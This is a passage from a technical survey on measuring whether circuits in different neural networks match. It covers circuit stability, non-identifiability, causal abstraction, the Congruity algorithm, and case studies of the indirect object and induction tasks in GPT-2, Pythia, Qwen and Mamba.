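Some of the instability comes from the cut-off. Suppose three edges have scores of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30 in one extraction, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.31 in the next. If we keep the top two edges each time, the circuits share one edge out of three, so their overlap is only 0.33 even though no score changed by more than 0.01.

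Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by keeping the score of every edge. This gives a soft circuit, whereas in a hard circuit each edge is either in or out. Sun compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation between their edge scores. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since small random differences can change the ranks of many unimportant edges. In the three-edge example, the rank correlation is 0.5, while the cosine similarity between the scores is above 0.999.

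Sun also defines circuit stability. We divide a task into subtasks and take the average similarity between the soft circuits of two randomly drawn subtasks. A model is ε-circuit stable if this average exceeds ε for every division considered. For addition, Sun divided the problems by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, which gives 64 subtasks. In Gemma-2-2B, linking subtasks whose circuits correlated at 0.6 or more produced roughly five groups. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 put all the subtasks in one group, which suggests that some components help with addition in general.

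Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20%. Sun takes this as a sign that the model doesn't use one general method of addition. The pattern is too regular to be extraction noise, but as Makou and colleagues point out, Sun did not test whether the differences between the circuits have functional consequences.

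To compare soft circuits, we still have to match their edges. If both circuits come from the same model, each edge has an obvious counterpart, but two models with different numbers of heads have different lists of edges, so a rank correlation is undefined until we match them.

### Baselines for comparing two models

An overlap of 0.5 between two models' circuits is hard to interpret without a reference point. It is higher than the average overlap between repeated extractions from Pythia-1.4B (0.385) but far lower than the average for Pythia-70M (0.795). Researchers therefore need to repeat the extraction within each model, using new prompts, to learn how much agreement to expect from identical mechanisms. Banerjee and colleagues made such comparisons within single models. On PACS, circuits from the same domain differed by 0.096 on average and circuits from different domains by 0.501.

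A lower reference point is also necessary. Randomly chosen edges would make it too low, since two random selections of 5% of a model's edges have an overlap of only about 0.026. Circuits for unrelated tasks, one from each model, are better because they include the machinery that most tasks share. They should go through the same matching procedure, because matching alone can raise the overlap. In the two-head example, free relabelling made any two circuits that each run through a single head match perfectly.

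Suppose two models' addition circuits have an overlap of 0.50. If repeated extractions of the addition circuit within each model overlap by 0.60 on average, and an addition circuit in one model overlaps by 0.45 with a grammar circuit in the other, the addition circuits are only a third of the way from unrelated to identical. The Circuit Alignment Score already makes half of this correction by subtracting the similarity between different classes. The same subtraction would work between models, with tasks in place of classes and models in place of domains.

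Researchers can test whether two graphs from the same model are interchangeable by running each circuit on the other's prompts. They can't run one model's edges inside another, so they have to compare circuits from different models indirectly, for instance by checking whether both circuits fail on the same variants of a task.

### When rotation matters

If the nodes are attention heads, feed-forward layers or individual neurons, rotating the residual stream doesn't change the graph. Every head and neuron still receives the same numbers, including in patched runs, so every edge keeps its score. The only remaining difference is the order of the heads and neurons, which a graph kernel ignores.

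If the nodes are single coordinates of the residual stream, rotating the stream changes the graph. A head that writes (1, 0) has an edge to one coordinate. After a 45-degree rotation it writes (√½, √½) and has edges to two, although the model computes the same function. If the nodes are sparse autoencoder features, rotating the autoencoder along with the stream leaves their activations unchanged. But researchers train a new autoencoder for each model, and it may find different features. They then have to match the features, usually by their activations, which makes the comparison depend on the inputs again.

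Graphs of heads avoid the rotation problem by leaving out what passes along each edge. An edge weight measures how strongly one head affects another, but doesn't show whether the information passed between them is a name, a position or a grammatical number. To distinguish these cases, we could label each head with its QK and OV matrices, or each edge with the direction it uses in the residual stream. But those labels rotate with the stream, so we would have to align the two models before comparing their labels.

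## Comparing every implementation of an algorithm

Repeated extractions from the same Pythia model gave noticeably different graphs that functioned similarly. Makou and colleagues suggest that discovery methods pick from a class of interchangeable circuits instead of recovering a unique one. If so, the distance between two individual circuits depends partly on which circuits the researchers happened to find. An alternative is to compare all the circuits that carry out one algorithm with all the circuits that carry out another.

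### Several circuits in one network

The XOR function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is true when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network with four hidden neurons computes

½·relu(x1 − x2) + ½·relu(x2 − x1) + ½·relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

and answers "true" when the result is above ¼. The table shows what each neuron contributes.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Output |
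|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 each detect a different case in which only one input is on. Neuron 3 responds if at least one input is on, and neuron 4 cancels that response if both are. Each pair gives the right answer for every input without the other, so the network contains two circuits with no neurons in common. Six of the 15 non-empty subsets of these neurons classify every input correctly.

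A circuit can also have several interpretations. Neuron 4 is active only when both inputs are 1. If "active" means true, the neuron computes AND, and the circuit computes "OR but not AND". If "inactive" means true, the neuron computes NAND, the opposite of AND, and the circuit computes "OR and NAND".

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In a network trained on XOR, they found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from an algorithm, looked for neurons that could hold its variables, and found 159 minimal mappings.

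This problem is called non-identifiability. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and an example with handwritten digits had 3,209 circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. The counts probably include many near-duplicates. For instance, some of the six circuits in the four-neuron network differ only by an unnecessary neuron.

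Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, which suggests that toy networks may not be unusual in this respect. They used the indirect object task, in which the model completes prompts like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each scored the correct name above the other name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random selections of the same sizes would share only about 46 edges.

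The intact model may not use both circuits. When the researchers removed only the first circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. A search over about 32,500 edges may have assembled a path that the model doesn't normally use.

Other evidence suggests that the problem varies from case to case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested models from three families and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits found with different but defensible methods were not functionally interchangeable, unlike those of Makou and colleagues.

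Non-identifiability makes any distance between single circuits unreliable. If one team extracts neurons 1 and 2 from the four-neuron XOR network and another extracts neurons 3 and 4 from an exact copy, the two circuits have nothing in common. Taking the smallest distance over all pairs of circuits instead would violate the triangle inequality. The four-neuron network would be at distance 0 both from a network with only the first pair of neurons and from one with only the second pair, but those two networks are not at distance 0 from each other.

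### Testing whether a network carries out an algorithm

To compare all the implementations of an algorithm, we need a rule for what counts as an implementation. The usual rule is causal abstraction. An algorithm abstracts a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes inside the network.

An algorithm for the indirect object task might have one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and output the other person. In the prompt about Mary and John, John is the giver and comes second, so the answer is "Mary". If we replace the variable with its value from a prompt in which the first person is the giver, the algorithm answers "John". To test a network, we make the same replacement in the part of its activations that is supposed to hold the variable. The network's interchange intervention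 accuracy is the share of these replacements after which it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The variable can be spread across many neurons, so an alignment map translates the activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations because they assume that networks encode information linearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is trivial. Some alignment map makes any algorithm for a task fit any network perfectly, under these assumptions:

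- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some activations produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, then make every swap result in activations that produce the required answer. The paper describes this as a form of extreme overfitting.

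Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. Using flexible non-linear maps, they fitted the indirect object algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. In a small network whose task was to classify whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy before any training.

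Linear maps tracked the model's real ability better than non-linear maps did. Pythia-410M began to learn the indirect object task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of the linear maps followed its performance fairly closely. Non-linear maps also failed when the test prompts contained new names, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some false fits. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Researchers who restrict the maps may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, but the test is meaningless if the maps are unrestricted.

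### The distance between two sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses causal abstraction to define when two interpretations are equivalent. They are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. An implementation is any setting of a circuit's weights that fits the interpretation under a permitted alignment.

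This definition allows for non-identifiability. The four-neuron XOR network implements both algorithms, so it belongs to both sets. If the alignments are suitably restricted, a network with only neurons 1 and 2 belongs to just one set. The sets overlap but aren't identical, so the algorithms count as different.

To measure how far apart two sets are, Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance. For each implementation in one set, we find the distance to the nearest implementation in the other, and take the largest of these distances. We then do the same in the other direction and keep the larger result:

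D(A, B) = the larger of maxₐ min_b d(a, b) and max_b minₐ d(a, b).

For example, every number in {0, 1} is also in {0, 1, 5}, but 5 is 4 away from the nearest number in the smaller set, so the Hausdorff distance is 4. For neural networks, d compares the internal activations of two implementations on the task's inputs. If d obeys the triangle inequality, so does D. A single unusual implementation can determine D, as 5 does in the example.

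Interpretive compression is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. If an interpretation specifies every weight, it has only one implementation and its compression is zero. The interpretation "the network gives the right answer" fits every network that solves the task, so its compression is as large as possible.

The choice of alignments matters here too. Sun and Toneva proved that if we allow every alignment, any two circuits that compute the same function are equivalent, provided each has at least one unused component. An unrestricted map can pack everything one circuit computes into the other's unused component, so interpretive equivalence becomes the same as functional equivalence.

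### Bounds from representation similarity

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva relate D to a quantity that researchers can estimate, the representation distance r. They collect the activations from all of a model's layers and look for the linear map that best turns them into the other model's activations without lengthening any vector. They do the same in the other direction, and r is the larger of the two errors.

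Permutations and rotations don't change r, and the models can have different widths and depths. But r is more lenient than the symmetries justify because, like CKA, it is unchanged by rotations even in neuron layers, and because the map can also mix layers.

Two inequalities connect r to the distance between interpretations:

D ≤ κ1 + κ2 + 2ω + r + δ1 + δ2 + Δ

D ≥ (r − δ1 − δ2 − Δ) / (ℓ + 1)

| Term | Meaning |
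|---|---|
| κ1, κ2 | The compression of each interpretation |
| ω | The error in recovering the measured part of a circuit from the model's representations |
| δ1, δ2 | For each model, the error in predicting the output linearly from any layer, or any layer from the output |
| Δ | A limit on how much the two models' outputs differ on the task |
| ℓ | How strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representations |

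The upper bound is useful only when compression is small. If two models have the same interpretation, D is zero, but the bound is still at least twice the compression.

The lower bound is never useful. In a lemma, Sun and Toneva prove that r is at most δ1 + δ2 + Δ, because we can predict one model's layers from the other's by going through the outputs. The numerator is therefore never positive, and the inequality only guarantees that D is at least some number that is zero or negative. The paper describes representation similarity as necessary and sufficient for interpretive equivalence, but these bounds don't establish that.

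### The Congruity algorithm

In practice, Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity, which doesn't require anyone to interpret the models:

1. Find the components of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Make two variants of each model by changing or removing some of those components. The variants should still carry out the same algorithm.
3. Check whether the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second model. Score 1 if they are and 0 if not.
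4. Do the same for the second model, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat with new variants, and average the totals to get s, which lies between 0 and 2.

The congruity is

1 − |s − 1|.

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s and congruity are both about 1. If each model's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's, s is 2 and congruity is 0.

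Congruity can be high even when the variants are distinguishable, because opposite results for the two models can cancel. Suppose all of model 1's variants sit at a single point, and each variant of model 2 lies at distance 1 from that point in a different perpendicular direction. Model 1's variants are at distance 0 from each other and 1 from model 2's, so they always score 1. Model 2's variants are √2 ≈ 1.41 from each other but only 1 from model 1's, so they always score 0. The average total is 1 and congruity is a perfect 1, although the two groups never overlap. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the difference.

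Sun and Toneva offer a theorem connecting these comparisons to D, but it is wrong as stated. It gives a lower bound on how often a model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other model. The bound is 1 minus two probabilities that depend on a freely chosen margin ε. If ε is large enough, both probabilities are zero, so the theorem implies that this always happens, even for two models with the same set of variants, where it should happen only about half the time. The argument works if D exceeds the first interpretation's compression by at least 2ε, so the theorem can apply only to interpretations that are far apart.

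### Six hand-written algorithms

The evidence for Congruity is therefore mainly experimental. Sun and Toneva began with a task for which they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list, then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

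They wrote the algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. For each algorithm, they trained 100 transformers to reproduce its intermediate steps as well as its answers. The transformers had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between transformers that shared an algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. If the 0.43 includes comparisons of an algorithm with itself, the average between different sorting algorithms is lower. The sorting algorithms share their main step, so the score seems to reflect degrees of similarity.

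This is good evidence that the comparison can detect the same algorithm across architectures. However, the training forced each transformer to represent the algorithm's variables, which probably made the representations more alike than those of models that learn a task freely. The test also used variants with separately trained weights, so it doesn't cover the method Sun and Toneva used for existing language models, which was to make variants by altering unused components.

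### GPT-2 and Pythia

They next applied Congruity to the indirect object task, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by patching attention heads outside the known circuit, using prompts with the two names swapped. They compared the variants on 200 sentences.

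Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than the others, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. They concluded that researchers could study Pythia-160M to understand how Pythia-2.8B does this task.

The result agrees with the circuit studies, but the families also differ in their training text and position encoding. These differences could separate the representations even if all the models used the same algorithm. A stronger test would include models from different families that use the same algorithm, or models from one family that use different algorithms.

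In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva looked for simpler tasks that could help explain how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text. They compared how it predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech from examples in a prompt. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. These scores are hard to interpret without a known answer. Even the figure for all tokens is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms.

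### Linear maps and small samples

Representation distance assumes that linear maps capture the relevant similarities. Sun and Toneva point out that other measures could replace it, but Sutter and colleagues' result limits how flexible such measures can be. Even linear maps can fit too well when, as here, the models have far more coordinates than test sentences. The method therefore depends on the rule against lengthening vectors, or on testing the maps with new sentences, to tell models apart.

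### Choosing which components to vary

Congruity doesn't require a complete interpretation, but researchers must know which components they can safely change. Sun and Toneva argue that identifying these components is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because researchers only need to find individual components whose removal has no effect.

Researchers have to test the changes together, because testing each one separately may miss their combined effect. In the XOR network, removing neuron 1, 2 or 3 by itself leaves every answer correct, so each of them looks unimportant. Removing all three leaves only neuron 4, and the network then never answers "true".

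Even then, the variants depend on the choice of circuit. Every variant keeps the algorithm of neurons 1 and 2 if we treat neurons 3 and 4 as unused, and the other algorithm if we treat neurons 1 and 2 as unused. Two teams could therefore start from the same network and sample implementations of different algorithms. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the changes researchers make determine which level of interpretation Congruity compares.

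### How much of the set the variants cover

Changing only unused components also leaves the circuit intact, so the variants can't include networks that carry out the same algorithm with differently arranged heads or neurons, even though those networks are also implementations of it. If two models use the same algorithm but wire it differently, each model's variants may resemble each other more than they resemble the other model, which would make congruity too low.

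Sampling widely enough could be very expensive. Sun and Toneva calculated how many random variants we need to estimate an interpretation's compression. We divide the set of implementations into C small regions, and let p be the probability that a random variant falls in the least likely one. To estimate the compression to within about the width of a region, with a probability of error of at most q, it is enough to draw

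(ln C − ln q) / p

variants. With 1,000 equally likely regions and a 5% chance of error, this is about 9,900. Congruity is an average, so it needs fewer samples to give a stable number, but a stable number can still describe only a small part of the set. In the indirect object test, there were ten variants of each model.

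## Case studies of the same task in different language models

Sun and Toneva checked their Congruity scores for GPT-2 and Pythia against earlier circuit studies, which did not use a general distance measure. In most such studies, researchers work out how each model does a task and then judge whether the circuits are alike. Their verdicts are hard to combine because they use different criteria. Some researchers may call two circuits similar because they follow the same algorithm, while others may call them different because one needs many more components.

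### Networks that learn group operations

Chughtai and colleagues chose a task for which mathematicians have a complete list of building blocks. The task uses a group, which is a set of operations that combine to give other operations in the set. Examples are the 120 ways of reordering five objects and the addition of hours on a clock. Given two operations a and b, the network has to name the single operation, ab, that has the same effect as both together.

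They concluded that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. A representation is a rule that gives each operation a matrix ρ(a), such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. When c = ab, the two matrices cancel and the score is highest.

On a 12-hour clock, we can represent hour a by a rotation of 30ka degrees, where the whole number k is the frequency. When adding hours a and b, each candidate answer c gets a score of 2cos(30k(a + b − c)°). For 10 + 5, the right answer, 3, scores 2 with either k = 1 or k = 5, but the wrong answer 4 scores 1.73 with k = 1 and −1.73 with k = 5. Two networks with different frequencies can therefore follow the same algorithm and still have quite different activations and output scores.

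Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and found this algorithm in all 56 networks. The product matrices ρ(ab) accounted for only 8 to 17% of the variance in the hidden neurons' activations, but removing them made the predictions worse than random guessing. However, in 50 training runs on the group of permutations of five objects, the networks did not always learn the same representations. They most often learned two of the six available, and sometimes more.

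All these networks use the same algorithm, but many of them use different sets of representations, so whether they count as alike depends on which is compared. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. For language tasks, nobody has a list of all the possible building blocks, so researchers have to decide what to count as the same.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 and Pythia

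The best-studied language circuit is the one for the indirect object task, in which the model has to complete the prompt about Mary, John and the apple with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) worked it out for GPT-2 Small. The circuit has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
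3. Name-mover heads, which this signal steers away from "John", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They used path patching, which replaces one head's output but lets the change reach only chosen later components. They counted the circuit as the same if the larger model had the same kinds of heads, connected in the same order, and it does. The one notable difference is in the negative mover heads, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. In GPT-2 Small these heads attend to all the names, which may hedge the prediction. In GPT-2 Medium the one active negative head attends only to the second "John", so it lowers the score of the wrong answer, and it affects the result more than any other head.

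In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the total effect at each of the three steps came from the expected kinds of heads in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At the last step, name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads (which lower the scores of words that have already appeared) accounted for more than 70% of the heads' direct effect on the answer. At the other two steps, the expected heads' share was generally above 50%.

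These shares stayed fairly level through training, even though individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and lost that role at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. Comparing lists of heads would have shown that the circuit changed, but Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm had stayed the same.

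The criterion is lenient in two ways. A share of 50% leaves half the effect to unclassified heads, which could work differently in each model. The measure for the first step also counts induction heads and duplicate-token heads together, so it cannot show that the circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads while the larger models' circuits do.

The two studies also show a similarity between models from different families. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the right one. GPT-2 Medium is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 Small in this respect, although the Congruity scores mostly grouped the models by family.

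### How many heads a task needs

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) counted how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, before a model lost 80% of its performance on the task. This criterion does not depend on what the heads do. The induction task was to continue random sequences in which a token reappears.

| Model | Removals, indirect object task | Removals, induction task |
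|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

By this criterion, the Qwen circuits are much more concentrated. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so removing a set disables every head that uses it. If so, the two columns count different things. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set, so one removal can disable six heads, and six removals up to 36. Counted by disabled heads, the Qwen circuits are no smaller than those in Pythia-1.4B.

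In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both the indirect object task and recalling facts are in the first layer. Heads there may do work that every task depends on. As a control, Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle layers, which caused no damage, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the attention type.

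The count also depends on whether the model can do the task. Pythia-160M did worse than random guessing on the repeated sequences, and Venkatesh reports that it has no measurable induction circuit. But Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the same model's circuit for indirect object identification.

Circuits for comparing numbers are also concentrated in some models and distributed in others. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 Small relies mainly on two attention heads, while Pythia-160M uses five heads and a group of feed-forward neurons in its last two layers. Those neurons contribute about as much to subject-verb agreement, so they aren't specific to number comparison. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* found the same contrast between the Qwen family and others in models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Both papers compare circuits by where the relevant signal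 comes from. Circuits that differ in this way could still carry out the same steps, just as one neuron and a hundred copies of it can compute the same function.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

The language models in the studies above are all transformers, which have attention heads. Wang and colleagues compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads. The two models use the same tokenizer, were trained on the same text, and have residual streams of width 768, but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12.

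Since the models have few comparable parts, the researchers first extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which turn a stream vector x into a long list of feature activations and then rebuild x from them:

fᵢ(x) = relu(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction in the stream that represents feature i. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer of each model.

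They then ran both models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated with it most. The table gives the average of these best correlations, along with three reference points.

| What the Pythia features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Features of a second Pythia-160M, trained from another seed | 0.725 |
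| Features from new autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Random features, equally sparse | below 0.2 |

A model doesn't match itself perfectly because the autoencoders find somewhat different features each time, which lowers the average match score by 0.194. Training a second Pythia lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture to Mamba by only 0.044. More than 55% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.7 in Mamba, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Among the models' neurons, fewer than 15% had a match above 0.4.

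The high average may overstate the similarity between the models, because each Pythia feature is matched independently and many can share the same Mamba feature. Khosla and Williams pointed out this weakness for neurons. The best matches are also mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. For complex features, the correlation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features seemed to concern the same theme. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that only one architecture has, because a low correlation might just mean that the feature is complex. They used GPT-4o to rate complexity, but its ratings explained only 29% of the variance in human ratings.

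The measure also depends on which model it starts from, so it isn't a distance. When the researchers started from Mamba's features and looked for matches in Pythia, the average rose to 0.74. They attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features.

### Induction without attention heads

Wang and colleagues next compared the circuits for induction. If a text contains "cat sat on" and later "cat", induction predicts "sat". In a transformer, a previous-token head first adds information about "cat" to the position of "sat". When "cat" reappears, an induction head attends to "sat" because it follows an earlier "cat", and copies it.

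Mamba carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the few before it. If cᵢ is the result of this mixing at token i, the state changes according to

hᵢ = Fₐ(cᵢ)·hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ),

where Fₐ determines how much of the old state survives and F_b what the layer adds to it.

To find the circuit, the researchers replaced parts of this computation with values from a prompt in which another word followed the first "cat". Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for "sat" by 8 to 10 points. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none. They then traced when the information enters layer 17's state. Replacing the input to the state at "sat" made no difference, but replacing it one token later, at "on", lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. At that token, the convolution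 combines "cat" and "sat" and writes both into the state.

When there is no attention head to match, we can define a component's role by what information it takes in, what it passes on and how the output changes when we replace it. By this definition, Mamba's convolution has the same role as the previous-token head, linking a word to the one before it. The state in layer 17 has the same role as the induction head, supplying "sat" when "cat" appears again. The correspondence isn't exact, because the transformer's two heads are in different layers while both of Mamba's steps take place in one. A graph with whole layers as nodes would therefore have two nodes for the transformer and one for Mamba.

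Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same induction algorithm but acknowledge that they did not measure how similar the circuits are. Their criterion is easy to meet, because any model that completes such sequences has to link "sat" to "cat" somewhere and retrieve the link later. The one-token delay is more informative because the task doesn't require it. The researchers also saw this delay in a preliminary study of Mamba on the indirect object task but could not explain it.

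### Trott's five axes

Head numbers are arbitrary, so a claim such as "heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 track noun phrases" has no direct meaning for another model. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott) points out that this is true even for a retrained copy of the same model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five other ways in which circuits in different models can correspond.

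| Axis | What the circuits have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job, so removing them has similar effects |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are at a similar depth, either in absolute terms or relative to the whole model |
| Relational | They connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space |

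For Trott, two circuits must agree on the functional axis to count as the same, and agreement on the other axes strengthens the case. Distances between aligned weights belong on the configurational axis, where the least is known about language-model circuits. Makou and colleagues found relational evidence in Pythia's weights, where the heads that behave like induction heads are more strongly connected to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers are.

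Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M at 16 points in training. At each point, Trott measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token in a set of English stories.

The heads matched closely on the developmental axis. In all four model sizes, they emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The strength of the strongest head over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. The heads matched less closely on the positional axis. Even among seeds of Pythia-14M, which has only six layers, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

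The correlations are less striking than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Larger models also have more heads, so their strongest head would tend to score higher even if the heads were no more specialised on average. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not remove them to see what they contribute, so the study does not test the functional axis.

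### Different verdicts on the same two models

Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M show how far the verdict depends on the criterion. All the results below come from Wang and colleagues.

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Matching neurons | Fewer than 15% correlate above 0.4 | Different |
| Matching features, from Pythia to Mamba | 0.68, compared with 0.72 from Pythia to a second Pythia | Slightly less alike than two Pythias |
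| Matching features, from Mamba to Pythia | 0.74, compared with 0.71 from the second Pythia to the first | Slightly more alike than two Pythias |
| Depth of matching features | Layer 6 of 12 usually matches a layer near 12 of 24 | Alike in relative depth only |
| Steps of the induction algorithm | Link each word to the previous one, then retrieve the link | The same |
| Components that carry out the steps | Two attention heads in one model, a convolution and a state in the other | Different |
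| When the link is stored | One token later in Mamba | Different |

These conclusions are compatible. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation of induction carries over to Mamba can rely on the shared steps, at least as a starting point. But removing an attention head isn't a way to disable induction in Mamba, because Mamba has no attention heads.

### Why the percentages don't compare

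Percentages from different studies often measure different things. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues report is between the circuits for two tasks in one model, GPT-2 Medium, rather than between circuits in two models. The tasks are the indirect object task and one that asks for the colour of an object described earlier. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 were shared, four belonged only to the indirect object circuit and three only to the colour circuit. The 78% is therefore a Jaccard index, the 25 shared heads divided by all 32. As a share of the indirect object circuit alone, the same overlap would be 25/29, or 86%. Merullo and colleagues say that they have no exact solution to the problem of measuring overlap.

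Tigges and colleagues' figure of more than 70% is a share of an effect, so it can stay high even if every head in the circuit changes. Uddin and colleagues' scores of 0.68 to 0.73 for arithmetic circuits in different model families are meant to be shares of matching edges, while the similar figure of 0.681 for Pythia and Mamba is an average correlation. The share of Pythia features with a match in Mamba falls from over 55% to just over 25% when the threshold for a match rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

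Differences in circuit size also limit overlap. Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG needs 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC, another discovery method, to reproduce a model's behaviour equally well. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index could be at most 0.67 at a ratio of 1.5 and 0.2 at a ratio of 5. In Pythia, larger models generally need more heads and layers for the same task, so a small model's circuit cannot fully overlap with a large one's.

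Even within a single study, the type of autoencoder and the input text can affect the measured similarity more than the choice of models does. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, the average correlation was 0.643 with another type of autoencoder and 0.745 on computer code. That difference of about 0.1 is more than twice the change from replacing Mamba with a second Pythia.
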